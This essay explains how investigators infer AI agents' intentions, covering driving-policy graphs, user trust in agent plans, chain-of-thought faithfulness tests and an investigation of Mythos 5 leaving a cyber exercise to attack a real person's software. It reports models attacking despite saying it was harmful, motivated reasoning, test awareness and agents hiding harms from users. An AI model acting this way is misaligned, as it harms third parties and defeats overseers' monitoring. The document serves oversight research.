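*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. It lists safe desires, such as keeping to the lane, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign, which it defines as driving near one without braking or stopping.

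| Desire | Share of time attributed | Probability of fulfilment once attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| Letting a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |

A safety inspector would want to look at the drives behind the second and third rows. But the data don't justify the word "ignoring", because a car that has stopped at the sign and is pulling away again might also match the definition. Montese and colleagues also point out that a vehicle that doesn't slow down for a pedestrian may be steering around them or responding to a police officer directing traffic.

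Errors in the data also distort the computed intentions. In one drive, the car began moving into the left lane soon after joining a road, but its computed intention to do so appeared only later because the dataset's map was missing a lane divider. At night, the vehicle never seemed to intend either to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one, perhaps because the night drives were in areas without stop signs.

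Later in the same drive, another car cut in without signalling, and the recorded car braked. The program explained the braking by an intention to change to the left lane, which braking had a 20% chance of raising by 0.008. A person would say that the car braked to avoid a crash, but avoiding a crash was not on the list of desires.

### The same drivers under both measures

The policy graph uses the probability of the event as evidence of intention, while the quotient compares that probability with what other policies could have achieved. The table applies both approaches to invented cases, assuming the policy graph's probability estimates are correct.

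| Case | Lowest and highest possible probability | Agent's probability (policy-graph intention) | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes for a pedestrian | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Car speeds up towards a pedestrian | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Car skids on ice and almost cannot avoid a crash | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.955 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Driver wakes the neighbours on the way to work | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

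With a threshold of 0.5, a policy graph would classify the skidding car as intending to crash. The scope of agency prevents this mistake because it shows that the car could hardly affect the outcome. Both methods get the last case wrong. The driver was certain to wake the neighbours and could have avoided it by staying at home, so the quotient is at its maximum, although waking them was only a side effect. Ward and colleagues' test gets this case right, but it requires either the driver's utility or a way to fix the outcome and watch what the driver does.

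A car whose camera cannot detect pedestrians might drive just like one that aims at them, and it would then get the same quotient and the same policy graph. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot access the agent's beliefs, so they claim only incomplete evidence of intention. Their method also needs the policy as a table of states and actions, so an investigator would first have to convert a neural network into one, at least for the states that matter.

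Both methods also need someone to specify the outcome first, which is easy only after a collision. Neither examines how the network chooses its actions, so a high score means only that the behaviour is consistent with aiming for that outcome.

Removing the pedestrian from the simulation would help distinguish a car that cannot see the pedestrian from one that is trying to hit them. The blind car would drive the same way on the empty road, while the other would have no reason to speed up. The published case study varied the pedestrian's caution but never removed the pedestrian.

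## Language-model agents that state their intentions

Investigators of the simulated collision had to infer the car's aim from probabilities, but many people now use agents that describe their plans in words. These agents are built on language models, neural networks that first learn from a vast amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding them for answers that people prefer or for completing tasks successfully. A program connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a payment system, so some of the text it produces has effects in the world.

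For a language-model agent, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. A plan such as "compare the flights, then book the cheapest morning one" is therefore a series of actions by the same policy that will later book the flight.

### An explanation the agent writes itself

The other explanations of intentions in these cases come from outside the agent's output. Yau and colleagues recorded belief maps during training, and Bush and colleagues read the Sokoban agent's route from its activations. But a language-model agent writes its own stated plan, and nothing in that process guarantees that the plan is faithful.

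Training doesn't necessarily make an agent's stated plan match what it does. Suppose two agents book the right flight, but only one follows the plan it wrote. Both get the same reward for the booking, so that reward doesn't favour the accurate plan. If people also reward plans they like, training favours plans that look good to them, whether or not the agent follows them.

A stated plan can still affect what the agent does. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a belief map, this text becomes part of the input for everything the model generates afterward.

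Stated plans are also easy to use. Unlike SCoBots, they don't need a list of concepts chosen beforehand, because the model can mention anything it can put into words. The user can read the plan before the agent acts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, lists plan previews and confirmation of individual steps among the five most practical ways for people to oversee them.

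### Do people catch a flawed plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, CHI 2025) gave 248 people an assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging money and booking a flight. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. It wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could correct each action as the agent carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the result. Three of the six plans contained flaws. The table shows results for the 63 people who could change nothing.

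| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Check and pay a credit-card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the correct ones (86% versus 87%). He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

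The currency task is the clearest failure. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. A tutorial had explained this rule. The credit-card task is weaker evidence of failure. The researchers scored trust against the quality of the plan, and the agent usually reached the right result despite the plan's flaw, so people who trusted the plan were wrong by the study's measure but often right about the outcome.

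The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. The plan was correct, but the agent usually selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all the groups, 235 of 717 tasks with a high-quality plan still ended in a wrong result, so a person's approval of a good plan doesn't guarantee a correct action.

People judged the currency task more accurately after seeing what the agent did. Only 11% of this group had distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the result. But in the Japan task, more than half of the group trusted a wrong result.

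Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. The share of correct results in the currency task rose from zero to 10% in one editing group and 13% in the other. But people also damaged correct plans. In the alarm task, the two groups that could not edit were correct 95% and 89% of the time, compared with 75% and 82% for the groups that could. Correcting actions during execution helped significantly only with the trip to Japan, where it raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan.

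The participants were online workers doing invented errands for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, so they had less reason to be careful than people spending their own money. The flaws also made plans fail without making them dangerous, and users might have been more suspicious of a plan to send money to a stranger. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that could give users less practice at finding them.

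### Making people question a plan

If people accept plans because they look reasonable, an interface could make them think first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as working from a set of product reviews. The system produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before deciding whether the draft was ready.

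One group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, a second answered questions about how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third answered both sets, and a control group answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Asking both sets appeared to be ineffective or even harmful.

Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, but the questions about assumptions worked better. Writing tasks leave time to reflect, which people may not have when an agent asks for permission every few minutes.

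*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents, and found that how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. The 12 people in the first stage of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of everyday AI use, could describe having paid less attention to an agent but often did not notice this at the time. Automation bias is therefore hard for users to correct by themselves, since they may not know when they have stopped checking.

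### Does the reasoning match what drove the answer?

An agent's explanation can mislead even an attentive reader if it omits the real reason for an action. Researchers can test for such omissions in several ways.

The simplest way to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer is to plant a hint. Suppose researchers ask a model 200 questions, then repeat each one with a note suggesting a wrong answer. The model switches to the suggested answer on 50 questions, and its reasoning mentions the note on 15 of them. In the other 35 cases, the reader sees an argument for the answer but not the note that probably caused it. The measured faithfulness rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Some answers might have changed by chance, so researchers also need to measure how often the model changes its answer when a question is repeated without a hint.

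Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If a mistake inserted partway through leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. This is similar to editing the Sokoban agent's activations to see whether its route changes, except that the researchers edit words.

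*Lie to Me* also describes a comparison of three models trained to reason at length (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) with ordinary models. The reasoning models were substantially more faithful, but the test used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which relied on models' tendency to agree with the user.

Planted hints are artificial, so a model might be unfaithful about them and faithful otherwise. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore used ordinary questions without hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is contradictory answers, such as "yes" both to whether one river is longer than another and to whether it is shorter. If the model gives a sensible-looking argument each time, at least one of the arguments is a rationalisation or a mistake. The reasoning models were again more faithful than the others, but not entirely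 faithful.

Reasoning can also be accurate but leave out what the reader needs. For example, an agent might correctly report that it chose a supplier on price but omit that the supplier had asked for the customer's password. *Lie to Me* cites research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can use the reasoning to detect a problem. Models that appear faithful can still be hard to monitor if they omit key factors, and the amount they omit varies sharply between model families.

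*SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where a fact about a person made the requested action harmful. In three versions, the agent had to pass through a page containing that fact. A DeepSeek model received the page before its decision in every run, but still took the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact was placed. *SEAM* also compared what agents told the user in three sets of runs. Agents took the harmful action without mentioning the harm in 76.7%, 50.3% and 14.5% of runs. They told the user about the harm and still took the action in no more than 1.6%.

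A plan approved at the start would not have helped with this, because the agent learned the decisive fact only after it had begun. The user would have needed a second warning at that point.

### One model's answers and its actions

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had no part in the test. During the incident, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

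Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in a simulation with no internet access. The model worked from a written summary of its progress, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. In some runs they let the model continue its task. In others, which started from the same summary, they asked it directly whether the attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

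After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

The experiment shows that a model's answer to a direct question can be a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a long task. It doesn't show a model admitting that an attack is harmful and then launching it, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so someone reading along would often have seen no mention of it.

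When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the target was real, the models sometimes gave reasons that didn't support their answers. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that favours completing tasks, although they had little direct evidence about the training. They warn that it could make harmful behaviour harder for monitors to catch.

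Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all from Anthropic. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning more often raised the possibility that it was being tested, so the improvement may reflect better recognition of tests, better behaviour, or both. All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and the researchers don't claim that it extends to other tasks.

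### Testimony that can be checked

The same investigation also gives a good reason to keep reading what models write. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-5.5 never got as far as delivering an attack, so a count of completed attacks would have made it look as safe as Opus 5.5. But in its reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models like GPT-5.5 might take such actions more often where the obstacles are smaller.

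The investigators acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' reasoning and answers, and that it is unclear how to verify either, but they say they could not have understood the incident without the reasoning. Like a witness's testimony, a stated plan can point investigators to something they would not have thought to look for, and they can compare it with what happened, but it doesn't prove that what it says is true.

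An agent's stated reasoning is stronger evidence when it reveals a harmful aim than when it reveals none. A plan to deceive a customer is enough reason to stop an agent, even if the agent might not have followed it. A harmless plan doesn't show that the agent is safe, because the plan may be unfaithful or incomplete, or the agent may depart from it later.

Software could reduce the need to trust a plan by enforcing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep limits in place when the agent changes its plan. If a user approved a plan to pay one named hotel up to £200, a program could block every other payment, much as a shield blocks risky actions, whether or not the plan described the agent's real reasons. Such a program can enforce only the details the plan spells out. In the study by He and colleagues,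 the agent that chose the wrong trip to Japan was following an approved step, so a program enforcing that plan would have allowed the choice.
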